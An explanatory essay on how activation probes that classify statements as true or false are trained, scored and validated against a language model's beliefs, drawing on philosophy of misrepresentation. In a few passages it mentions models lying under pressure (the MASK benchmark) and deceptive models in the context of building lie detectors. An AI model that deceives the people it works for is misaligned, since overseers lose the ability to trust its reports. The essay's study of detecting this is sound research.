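# Truth, Belief and Misrepresentation: How to Validate Activation Probes for Language Models

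## What does an activation probe measure, and what would it be for a model to believe something?

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers have built probes for grammatical number, verb tense and the position on a game board. Since about 2022 they have also built probes that classify statements as true or false. Many people hope to use these as lie detectors, by comparing what a model believes with what it says. But researchers train these probes on statements labeled by people, and the labels record what is true in the world rather than what the model thinks, if it thinks anything.

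Probing in general has a good record. The main example in Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes on its internal state classified each of the sixty-four squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. However, Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so a good score shows that the information can be extracted but not whether the model uses it.

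### Activations, layers and the last token

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens into later ones, and a small neural network transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final position to assign a probability to every possible next token. The vectors along the way are the model's activations. They are computed anew for each text, whereas the model's weights, the parameters set during training, stay the same.

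Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token, so a ten-token sentence produces about 1.3 million numbers. A probe normally uses only 4,096 of them, the vector for one token at one layer.

Researchers usually probe the activations at the last token of a statement. Information in these models flows only forwards, so in "The earth is round", the vector for "The" can contain nothing about "round". The vector at the end can draw on the whole sentence, so it is the sensible place to look if the model works out whether the statement is true. Most datasets end every statement with a full stop, and many researchers read the activations there. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tried both the full stop and the word before it and found little difference.

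The choice of layer matters more. Early layers have processed the sentence only a little. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares several kinds of probe on several models and finds that accuracy peaks in the middle layers in every case.

### Training a probe, step by step

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) give a fully specified procedure for building a probe in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They start with a list of statements, each labelled true or false. Their simplest list has 1,594 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half true and half false, taken from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which helped popularise the idea that models represent truth along a single direction. They run each sentence through the model and save the activation vector at the final full stop for every layer. They train on 1,116 of the sentences and hold out the other 478.

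Then comes the fitting. Call the saved vector for sentence $i$ at some layer $h_i$, and its label $y_i$, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. They subtract the average of all the training vectors, which leaves $\tilde h_i$, and fit a logistic regression:

$$p(y_i = 1 \mid \tilde h_i) = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is a list of 4,096 weights, one for each number in the activation. The probe multiplies each activation value by its weight and adds up the products, and the function $\sigma$ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Fitting adjusts $w$ in small steps to lower a penalty, which is $-\log p$ for true sentences and $-\log(1-p)$ for false ones. The penalty is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The finished $w$ is a direction in the space of activations,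 which researchers call a truth direction. The further a statement's activation lies along it, the closer the probe's output is to 1.

The last step is to test the probe on the 478 held-out sentences. This is necessary because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can almost always separate 1,116 training sentences perfectly, even if their labels have been shuffled at random. Only sentences outside the training set can show that the probe has found something general. Some researchers set a harder test by holding out a whole topic. In a 2023 study that Levinstein and Herrmann reconstructed, Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on a sixth.

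The classifier is kept simple because a flexible one can memorise its training examples, or compute the property from other information in the activations, and then its success is better evidence about the probe than about the model. Flexibility doesn't seem to help much here anyway. Of the four types that *How Context Shapes Truth* compares, logistic regression and another linear method did best, and a small neural network did worse. Subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones also worked reasonably well.

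### How researchers score a probe

Three measures recur in this literature.

Accuracy is the share of statements the probe classifies correctly at a chosen cut-off, usually 0.5. A probe that is right on 90 of 100 statements has an accuracy of 90%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on true statements and its accuracy on false ones. If 90 of 100 statements are true and the probe calls everything true, its accuracy is 90% but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 100% and 0%.

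AUROC, often shortened to AUC, is the probability that a probe gives a randomly picked true statement a higher score than a randomly picked false one. If a probe scores two true statements 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1, it orders three of the four true-false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

AUROC is convenient because it needs no cut-off, but it can make a probe look somewhat better than it is. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how fine-tuned models treat descriptions of their users, used a probe consisting of a single direction from layer 49 of Qwen3-32B, fitted on four sets of 354 statements about cities and Spanish–English translations. Across fifteen fine-tuned models, the AUROC on 200 held-out statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. But with a cut-off strict enough to misclassify only 1% of the false statements,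 the probe correctly classified a median of only half of the true ones.

A probe's score also depends on the prompt, the type of statement and the layer, so it doesn't describe the model as a whole. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the direction they obtained for simple facts was almost at right angles to the one from the bare statement. Their probes were nearly perfect on simple city facts from early or middle layers, but became good on sums only in much later layers. A probe can still sometimes work in a new format. The one in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) was trained on plain text but reached an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B on statements in chat format.

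### Truth label, belief, assertion and probe reading

All three measures compare the probe's output with the labels. To see what that leaves out, it helps to keep four things apart.

The truth label (T) is the "true" or "false" that people assign to a statement. The belief (B) is what the model takes to be true. The assertion (O) is what the model says about the statement, and the probe reading (R) is the verdict or score that the probe gives. The first three terms come from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models lie under pressure, which uses slightly different letters. Under its definitions, a model is accurate when B matches T and honest when O matches B, so a model can be honest but wrong, or accurate but dishonest.

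Even T is not quite the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann note that the probe most directly learns to predict the label, and labels have flaws. For example, one published list of scientific facts includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is not unambiguously true.

Take the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The capital is Canberra, so T is "false". Most current models know this, but suppose one that doesn't. Some of the ways things could then stand:

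| Situation | T | B | O | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has it right and says so | false | false | false | false |
| The model is mistaken and sincere; the probe follows the truth | false | true | true | false |
| The model is mistaken and sincere; the probe follows the belief | false | true | true | true |
| The model is mistaken, but its instructions are to contradict the user, who has named Sydney | false | true | false | true |
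| The model knows better, but says Sydney under pressure | false | false | true | false |

For somebody who wants to know what the model believes, the second row is an error by the probe and the third is a success, but scoring against labels counts them the other way round.

Four quantities can't all differ if each is either 0 or 1, but they can if some of them come in degrees. The label is 0, but the model might have a credence of 0.8 in Sydney, tell the user that it is about fifty-fifty, and produce an activation to which the probe assigns 0.3.

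A probe could be right where the model is wrong, even though its only input is the model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to someone who forecasts share prices using only the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. By reversing whatever he says, she makes excellent forecasts that depend entirely on his opinions but contradict them. Fitting a probe to labels rewards the same strategy, because training penalizes the probe for missing the label but not for misreporting what the model believes.

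### What a belief would be in a language model

We can look up T, O and R, but B is harder to determine. An economist can use incentives to find out what a person believes. If someone announces a probability $x$ for an event and is paid $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it happens and $1-x^2$ if it doesn't, she does best on average by announcing the probability she really believes. In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note that this doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that we can infer what an animal believes from its behavior because we have a fair idea of what it wants, whereas we are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its wants. In ordinary conversation the model also does nothing but talk, so when it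 contradicts itself, we have no other behavior to show which statement it meant.

Researchers do have complete access to the inside of the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there for a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses that tag together with other information to work out what to output. The rest of this discussion relies on this notion of belief. A pattern in the activations that lines up with truth but that the model never uses would not be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's full account sets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. If the model that is wrong about Sydney has a belief in this sense, the mistake should turn up in more than one place, so that when asked for directions to the Australian parliament, the model should send people to Sydney.

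Ren and colleagues instead define belief by a model's behaviour. If the model gives a consistent answer to neutral questions when asked several times, without pressure to lie, they count that answer as its belief; otherwise they record "no belief". This definition is easier to apply and is good enough for many purposes. But it equates belief with a kind of assertion, so it can't detect when a model misreports its view without being pressured.

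Some people doubt that any of this applies to language models. In 2021 Bender and colleagues called them stochastic parrots, systems that stitch word sequences together by their statistics without reference to meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues more specifically that training only adjusts the model to predict tokens, so if it has beliefs at all, they are about which tokens go together and not about things in the world, such as Australia. Murray Shanahan's remark that a bare model does not "really" know anything is often quoted in support of this side, but in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) he says he never meant that such systems cannot have beliefs. He thinks the word "belief" fits poorly for a bare function from text to next-token probabilities, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. It fits better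 for a chatbot, though still with caveats, and better again for a system that can gather information by looking at images, running code or steering a robot.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the sceptics' argument is invalid because it infers the means a system uses from its goal. An investor may care only about her returns, but she still forms beliefs about companies in order to get them. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many matters. Likewise, telling true sentences from false ones might be a good way to predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that this shows only that models could have beliefs, and that whether they do is largely an empirical question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the newest evidence. Smolin and Wilder gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three fields (screening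 for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments), with 16 differently framed questions per case. From some of a model's answers they inferred a single number, its supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, on a generalised form of AUROC; weaker models did much worse. Smolin and Wilder set aside whether such predictive success is all there is to having a belief. Because they worked only from outputs, their result makes it reasonable to look for an internal tag but does not show that one exists, or that a probe trained on labels would find it.

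## Why must a belief be able to be false, and must a probe show that it can be?

People hold false beliefs, but the simplest account of what makes an internal state stand for something leaves no room for mistakes. Philosophers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to explain in physical terms how a brain state can be about anything. Researchers rely on much the same simple account when they judge a probe by how well its readings match the labels.

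### A horse, or a cow at night

Philosophers started by trying to explain what a mental state is about in terms of correlation. Smoke occurs with fire, so it carries information about fire, and perhaps a brain state is about horses because it occurs with horses. Jerry Fodor called the simplest version the "crude causal theory", on which a mental symbol expresses whatever property reliably causes it to occur.

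Suppose someone looks out at night and takes a cow for a horse. The state that usually occurs when horses are around occurs now too, and we want to say that this person has made a mistake. But cows at night are among the things that reliably cause the state, so on the crude theory it expresses the property "horse or cow at night". The animal outside has that property, so there is no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the state's meaning joins two alternatives with "or". Altschul (2015) credits Fodor with introducing it in 1984.

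Measuring the correlation more carefully only makes this worse. The usual measure is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $Z$ is the property, $h$ is the state, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose someone sees 100 animals: 50 horses, 40 cows by day and 10 cows at night. The state occurs for all the horses and for the 10 cows at night. Half the animals are horses, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether an animal is a horse. When the state is absent, the animal is certainly not a horse. When it is present, the chance of a horse is 50 in 60, which leaves 0.65 bits. Averaged over all 100 animals, 0.39 bits remain, so the state carries 0.61 bits about "horse". It carries 0.97 bits about "horse or cow at night", which leaves no uncertainty about that property.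 If we take a state to mean the property it correlates with most strongly, we will therefore choose one that the state never gets wrong.

Fred Dretske, who was influential in bringing information into these debates, defined it so that it could not be false. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a state carries the information that $p$, in his sense, only if the probability of $p$ given the state is 1, with certain background conditions in place. Natural signs work the same way, since spots don't mean measles if the patient doesn't have measles. A creature with beliefs can get things wrong, and in his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation", Dretske set out to explain this difference between minds and natural signs.

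One of Dretske's proposals was to tie a state's content to a learning period. While a child learns to recognise horses, the state comes to occur only with horses. The information it carries at the end of that period fixes what it represents, and later occurrences can then be false. One worry is that a cow at night would also have set off the state during the lessons, if one had come along, so it isn't clear why the lessons fix the content as "horse" and not "horse or cow at night". Fodor proposed instead that a state means whatever its other causal links depend on. Cows at night set off the "horse" state only because horses do, so if horses stopped causing it, the cows would stop too, but horses would still cause it if cows stopped. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation on the two philosophers, that neither proposal succeeds, and in particular that Dretske's appeal to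 learning doesn't establish that misrepresentation is possible.

A language model does have a clear learning period, since its developers normally freeze the weights before they release it. But nobody filters the training text so that a given state occurs only with true statements, and some of the text will assert that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If a state's content were fixed when training ended, a state that occurred with that error might mean "true, or often said", and the model would be right about Sydney. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception also gets it wrong every time anyone asks, and a theory that allows a state to stray occasionally from what it normally tracks doesn't automatically allow for such standing errors.

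### Error as malfunction

Teleosemantics, another family of theories, takes its notion of error from biology. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (johnswentworth and Petersen, 2025), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, explains it with an example that it links to the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping helps to explain why animals with hearts survived and had offspring, and the noise doesn't, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that has stopped still has that function but is failing to perform it. In the same way, a state whose function is to indicate horses still represents a horse when a cow sets it off, but it is malfunctioning.

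Versions of the theory differ over where to look for the function. Millikan emphasises the mechanisms that use the state, whereas Karen Neander emphasises the mechanism that produces it. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses Nicholas Shea's 2018 version to justify her criteria for language models. For Shea, a component represents a property if it carries information about the property and that information helps to explain how the system performs a "task function", which is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. On Harding's reading, a representation is incorrect because of its effect on behaviour, when it leads the rest of the system to treat an input as though it had a property that it lacks. For example, someone who mistakes a cow for a horse might go out to saddle it.

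It can be hard to say exactly what something's function is, though. In "Misrepresentation", Dretske discusses bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the earth's magnetic field directs them north and downwards, away from surface water, whose oxygen is poisonous to them. Southern bacteria have reversed magnets, and if someone moves them to the north, they swim up to the surface and die. Their magnets are misrepresenting if their function is to indicate water without oxygen, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working perfectly and only the environment is wrong. Harding notes that some theorists, among them followers of Neander, usually deny that an unhelpful environment can produce misrepresentation.

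The same ambiguity arises for language models. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a selective process of the kind that teleosemantics requires. This seems reasonable, but it leaves open what training selects a given state for. If the state's function is to mark true statements, it fails on the Sydney example, but if its function is to mark statements that a typical writer would accept, it may be doing well. Petersen makes a related point about the model as a whole. When a language model writes that the earth is flat, we can call that an error, just as we can when Wikipedia contains a false sentence, but the standard is ours. The model's own standard is predicting the next token, and by that standard it may have done well.

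### What the problem looks like inside a network

johnswentworth carries the problem over to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He imagines an image-generating network that receives a blurry picture of a cow at night, activates its internal vector for horses and sharpens the picture into a horse. Interpretability researchers mostly look for a vector that becomes active if and only if horses are involved. The network's real horse vector would fail that test. It would seem to respond to a mixture of things, horses and some cows, when in fact the network is sometimes mistaken about what is in front of it. His suggestion is to ask what training optimised the vector for, as well as what it responds to, although he isn't convinced that this is the right solution.

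The same applies to truth probes, with "true" in place of "horse". A direction that carried a model's beliefs would look like a slightly inaccurate truth detector, and a researcher would probably treat its disagreements with the labels as noise and look for a layer with fewer of them.

In the comments on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, one reader rejects functions altogether and says that predictions make a state mistaken. Suppose the horse state comes on and the observer expects that a torch will show brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability. Then "horse or cow at night" accurately describes what the state means. But if the observer confidently expects a horse and the torch shows a cow, the observer was wrong. The reader adds that we can be right or wrong about whether something in the sky is a star or a comet, even though the difference didn't particularly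 matter to our ancestors' survival. Another reader doubts that past selection can rule out "horse or cow at night" at all. If none of someone's ancestors saw a cow at night, nothing selected against responding to one. That reader suggests looking at future selection instead, so that the state is malfunctioning if its response to cows is going to get the person killed, or corrected by a friend.

For work on probes, I think predictions are the more practical test, because anyone can check what a model goes on to predict. Reconstructing what training selected a direction for is difficult, and a third reader questions whether training selects individual components for anything. A network could recognise objects perfectly with components that each respond to an odd mixture, such as horses, cows at night and submarines, if it had enough of them in a suitable arrangement. But a language model's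 final predictions are about tokens. If it predicts that a careless travel writer will put "Sydney" as Australia's capital, and the writer does, the prediction is correct, but we learn nothing from it about which city the model takes to be the capital. The useful predictions are those that depend on where the capital really is, like directions to the parliament.

When a truth probe gives a wrong answer, the model may be misrepresenting the world, or the probe may be mismeasuring the model. Suppose an interpretability tool finds a "cat" feature that also responds to raccoons. The model's cat detector may be fooled by raccoons, or the tool may have picked out something slightly different from the detector. Even if the detector at one layer is fooled, later layers may correct it, so that the model as a whole never confuses cats with raccoons. A truth probe's error could have any of these three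 explanations, and telling them apart requires an experiment on the model itself.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding sets out what such an experiment would be. She treats a model as a system $S$ that performs a task $D$, which is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. She cuts the model in two at some layer. The upstream part turns an input $s$ into an activation vector $h(s)$, and the downstream part turns that vector into an output. $Z$ is a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, and $h(D)$ is the whole pattern of activations across the inputs of the task. She suggests that $h(D)$ represents $Z$ if three criteria hold:

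- Information: $h(D)$ bears information about $Z$.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform $D$.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for $h(s)$ to misrepresent $Z$ for some input $s$ in $D$.

Harding offers these as building blocks that most philosophers of cognitive science would accept in some form, but doesn't claim they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

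An ordinary probe can show that $h$ carries information about $Z$. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains once we know $h$, so a low loss on held-out inputs guarantees a certain amount of mutual information between them. But as Belinkov warned in a review, the model may not use that information.

To test Use, Harding makes the information harder to read, which she calls an "ablate" intervention, and checks whether the output gets worse. The intervention changes $h(s)$ so that probes for $Z$ become less certain, while probes for other properties give about the same answers. Suppose a model has read "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it loses the information about whether the subject is singular, the two should move towards 50% each. If it gives "was" 99% instead, the output may be worse, but that isn't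 evidence that the model was using grammatical number, so Harding requires the output to get worse "in an expected way".

Testing for misrepresentation requires an intervention that supplies the right information instead of removing it. This is difficult because nobody knows how, or even whether, the downstream layers read part of speech from the vector. Harding therefore uses a set of probes to represent the ways they might do so. Each probe must succeed on held-out data and plausibly imitate what the downstream layers could do, which might mean that it has to be linear and no bigger than necessary.

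She then defines a "modify" intervention. Let $q$ be any assignment of probabilities to the labels, for instance "noun" 1 and everything else 0. The intervention $a$ changes the vector $h(s)$ to $a(h(s))$. It has to bring every probe $g$ in the set closer to $q$:

$$D_{KL}\big(q \,\|\, g(a(h(s)))\big) < D_{KL}\big(q \,\|\, g(h(s))\big)$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are the same. The intervention must also leave the predictions of probes for every other property roughly unchanged, which Harding calls the control condition. A "correct" intervention is a modify intervention in which $q$ is the truth about the input. By her definition, $h(s)$ misrepresents $Z$ if and only if a correct intervention improves the model's output in an expected way.

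Her example is a made-up mistake by BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers have fine-tuned it to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Someone suggests that BERT takes "waltzes" for a verb. With some illustrative numbers, the test would go like this:

1. Choose a layer, train several part-of-speech probes on it and keep those that do well on held-out words.
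2. Apply them to "waltzes". Suppose one gives "verb" 0.9 and "noun" 0.1. The truth is "noun" with probability 1, so the divergence is $-\log_2 0.1$, or 3.3 bits.
3. Change the vector, as little as possible, until all the probes have moved towards "noun". If this one now gives "noun" 0.7, its divergence has fallen to 0.5 bits.
4. Check that probes for other properties, such as the structure of the sentence, give about the same answers as before.
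5. Run the changed vector through the remaining layers. If BERT now gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the vector was misrepresenting "waltzes". If it doesn't, the mistake wasn't there, and the researcher can try other parts of the model.

Nobody can train a probe for every other property, so step 4 can only be approximate. Harding recommends controlling for many properties, since extra probes are easy to train, and comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size. She also says researchers should test Use on inputs the model handles well and Misrepresentation on inputs it gets wrong.

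The experiment distinguishes a missing representation from a mistaken one, since both can lead to the same wrong output. If the layer carries no information about part of speech, BERT has no representation there to be wrong. If the layer usually gets part of speech right and later layers use it, then a wrong value for "waltzes" is a mistake, and correcting it should improve the output. The same reasoning would apply to a model that is mistaken about Sydney, with truth as the property and directions to the parliament as the output.

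### Two lists without misrepresentation

Herrmann and Levinstein write about belief in particular, and none of their four criteria mentions error. They say a representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

The accuracy criterion requires the decoded values to be reasonably accurate on statements we'd expect the model to get right. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting someone whose language we don't know. We have to assume she is right about whether it's raining or whether there are chairs in the room, because otherwise we could never connect her words to the world. We can still allow that she is wrong about monetary policy. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but reasonableness is harder to test, and true beliefs do more to explain why a model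 performs well. They restrict the test to settled matters, which excludes statements like "Humans have free will", even though we might like to know what a model thinks about them. Once a method works on true beliefs, they hope to extend it to find systematically false ones.

Coherence requires the values assigned to statements to be consistent. A model with high confidence in a statement should have low confidence in its negation, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method should also work on combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". We can check coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent representation should assign the two possibilities probabilities that add up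 to one. One reason for the criterion is that earlier experiments found probes that broke down when negations were added to the sentences.

Uniformity requires the same representation, read in the same way, whether the subject is cities, numbers or job candidates. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a practical requirement, since a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that we couldn't make much use of. They concede some weak evidence against uniformity, because *The Geometry of Truth* found different directions for affirmative and negative statements about cities.

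Use requires that the model tend to determine its output by using the representation in the way that suits a belief. They illustrate this with an imaginary model that must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. At first it picks the umbrella. When a researcher pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it picks the newspaper instead, because that would still give some protection. The change makes sense if the activation represented a belief about umbrellas.

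They match their accuracy criterion with Harding's Information and their use criterion with her Use. They call her remaining criterion, Misrepresentation, "redundant for our purposes", arguing that a model with a representation of truth could misrepresent a claim by assigning it the wrong truth value, and that testing for use includes switching the truth values to see what happens.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also does without the criterion, but he thinks the argument for it is wrong. In his account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature that the system can exploit, exploiting that information enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour. Harding follows Shea in holding that, if representations explain why a system succeeds, misrepresentations should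 explain why it fails. Yetman replies with an example about maps of Toronto. A driver who lines up an accurate map the wrong way round will keep getting lost. Another driver, whose map is right about the highways and wrong about everything else, will do as well as anyone if she uses only highways. Since accurate maps can lead to failure and inaccurate ones to success, he concludes that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing, and that we don't need misrepresentation to decide whether something is a representation. He adds in a footnote that knowledge can't be false, yet we'd hardly say it represents nothing.

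| | Harding | Herrmann and Levinstein | Yetman |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state carries information | Information | Accuracy | Information |
| The system uses it | Use | Use | Exploitability, Behavior, Role |
| Related statements get consistent values | – | Coherence | – |
| One representation covers all subjects | – | Uniformity | – |
| The state can be wrong | Misrepresentation | Redundant | Unnecessary |

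Yetman's examples are persuasive against the idea that errors always lead to failure, but Harding says only that they typically do. The examples are less persuasive against the criterion itself. The map with the wrong side streets still misrepresents Toronto, and the driver will find out as soon as she leaves the highway. Knowledge is no objection either, because the criterion is that a kind of state can be wrong, even if some instances of it can't be. Altschul attributes a similar principle to the philosopher Tyler Burge, that one instance of a type of perceptual state can be accurate and another, in a different context, inaccurate. Yetman also says that his conditions are for representation in general and that he takes no position on belief.

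But his upside-down map does cause trouble for Harding's test. Suppose a user tells a model to answer every question wrongly. If the model believes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it might say "Canberra". If a researcher corrects the belief, it might say "Sydney". By the usual measure the output has got worse, although the model's belief is now true. Harding could reply that the task has changed, and that the output has improved by the standard of the new task. But then the researcher has to know what the model is trying to do, which is the difficulty that Herrmann and Levinstein raise about use. A deceptive model benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but behaves very differently. For beliefs, it therefore seems better to check whether the output changes to fit the corrected belief than to check whether it improves.

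### Is the criterion redundant?

Herrmann and Levinstein are right that a model's representation of truth can have the wrong value. But their argument begins with "if a model has a representation of truth", and a probe study is supposed to find out whether the model has one. At the start, the researcher has only a direction that correlates with labels. When the reading for a statement is wrong, either the model or the probe could be mistaken, and calling the direction a representation of truth assumes that the mistake is the model's.

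Testing for use shows that the state can be false, at least in principle, which is all that Harding's third criterion requires. In the umbrella example, the researcher in effect gives the model a false belief, and the model acts on it. But this doesn't show that the probe will read "true" when the model comes to a false belief without the researcher's intervention.

Here is a toy example in which it isn't. Imagine that the activation for a statement has only two numbers. The first, $b$, is the model's own tag: it is $+1$ if the model takes the statement to be true and $-1$ if not, and the later layers use it. The second, $c$, is a trace of the right answer, also $+1$ or $-1$, that the later layers ignore. For every statement that the model gets right, $b$ and $c$ are equal. Now someone fits a probe to truth labels, on data that include a few of the model's mistakes. Since $c$ always agrees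 with the label and $b$ doesn't, $c$ will get more weight. Let the probe's score be

$$b + 2c$$

with a positive score read as "true". When the model is right, the score is 3 or −3. For "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which this model wrongly accepts, $b$ is $+1$ and $c$ is $-1$, so the score is −1 and the probe's reading is "false".

This probe meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. It is perfectly accurate. Its verdicts are coherent, because true statements never contradict each other, and they are equally accurate on every subject. It even passes a simple test for use. For a true statement that the model accepts, $b$ and $c$ both start at $+1$. Pushing the activation backwards along the probe's direction lowers $b$ by 1 for every 2 that it takes off $c$. Once $b$ is negative, the model behaves as if the statement were false. But the probe is wrong about what the model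 believes on every statement where the model is mistaken.

Harding's test wouldn't expose this probe on the Sydney statement either. Pushing the score further below −1 would also turn $b$ negative, the model would stop sending visitors to Sydney, and the researcher would conclude that the activation vector had been misrepresenting the capital. That conclusion would be correct, because $b$ was wrong, but it concerns the vector, and the probe had scored the statement as false all along. A belief must be able to be false because otherwise a model could never be mistaken, and interventions like Harding's can show that a model has states that can be false. To find out whether a particular probe reads those states, we have to check its scores on statements that the model gets wrong without intervention. A real model may contain nothing like $c$, and then the worry would be unfounded, but we can't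 find out from the probe's scores on statements that the model gets right, because $b$ and $c$ are the same there.

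## What does a high score against true labels say about belief?

Suppose a model has a definite belief about each of 1,000 statements and is right about 900 of them. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would disagree with the labels on the other 100, so it would score 90%.

Now suppose another probe on the same model scores 95%, which makes it the better probe by the usual standard. It can correctly read at most 50 of the model's 100 false beliefs, because reading a false belief correctly requires an output that differs from the label, and this probe's output differs from the label on only 50 statements. It reaches 50 only if the model has a false belief about every one of those statements, and a probe that scored 100% would read none of the false beliefs correctly.

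### What a score implies in general

Let $b$ be the model's accuracy, $p$ the probe's accuracy, and $x$ the share of statements on which both match the label. Every statement then falls into one of four groups:

- both are right: $x$
- only the model is right: $b - x$
- only the probe is right: $p - x$
- both are wrong: $1 - p - b + x$

None of these shares can be negative, so $x$ can't exceed the smaller of $p$ and $b$, and it can't fall below $p + b - 1$. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), which compares language models with compressed copies of themselves, gives the same limits for how often two models both answer correctly. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the probe agrees with the model when both are right and also when both are wrong. Their agreement is

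$$A = x + (1 - p - b + x) = 1 - p - b + 2x$$

and putting in the limits on $x$ gives

$$p + b - 1 \;\le\; A \;\le\; 1 - |p - b|$$

The lower limit holds when $p + b - 1$ is positive, which is true whenever the probe and the model both do better than chance. The 95% probe agrees with the model's beliefs between 85% and 95% of the time.

Let $F$ be the share of the model's false beliefs that the probe reads correctly. This is the share of statements on which both are wrong, divided by $1 - b$. Both can't be wrong more often than the probe is, so when $p$ is above $b$,

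$$F \le \frac{1-p}{1-b}$$

which for the 95% probe is 0.05/0.10, or one half. The two quantities are related by $A = p + b - 1 + 2(1-b)F$. So for a given model and a given score, how well a probe agrees with the model's beliefs depends entirely on what it does with the false ones.

High agreement can also be a coincidence. If the probe's errors have nothing to do with the model's, they will still agree on a share $pb + (1-p)(1-b)$ of the statements, which is 82% when both are 90% accurate. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, met this problem when they compared people with image-recognition networks. They corrected for it with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

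$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. On two of the three kinds of altered image, the kappa between networks and people was close to zero, although the networks made very similar errors to one another.

The table applies these formulas to several possible probes on the 1,000 statements.

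| Probe | Score against labels | False beliefs read correctly (of 100) | True beliefs misread (of 900) | Agreement with belief | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads belief perfectly | 90% | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Errs only where the model is right | 90% | 0 | 100 | 800 | −0.11 |
| Errs independently of the model | 90% | 10 | 90 | 820 | 0.00 |
| Best case at 95% | 95% | 50 | 0 | 950 | 0.64 |
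| Worst case at 95% | 95% | 0 | 50 | 850 | −0.07 |
| Reads the truth perfectly | 100% | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0.00 |

The top two probes have the same score, but one agrees with the model about everything and the other about only 800 statements. The probe with a perfect score has a kappa of zero. AUROC has the same problem. If half the statements are true and the model's mistakes are split evenly between true and false ones, a probe that detects belief perfectly and gives yes-or-no verdicts has an AUROC of 0.90, while a probe that detects truth perfectly has 1.00.

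If probes at two layers score 90% and 95%, researchers will normally pick the second. For this model, they would be giving up any chance of reading more than half of its false beliefs.

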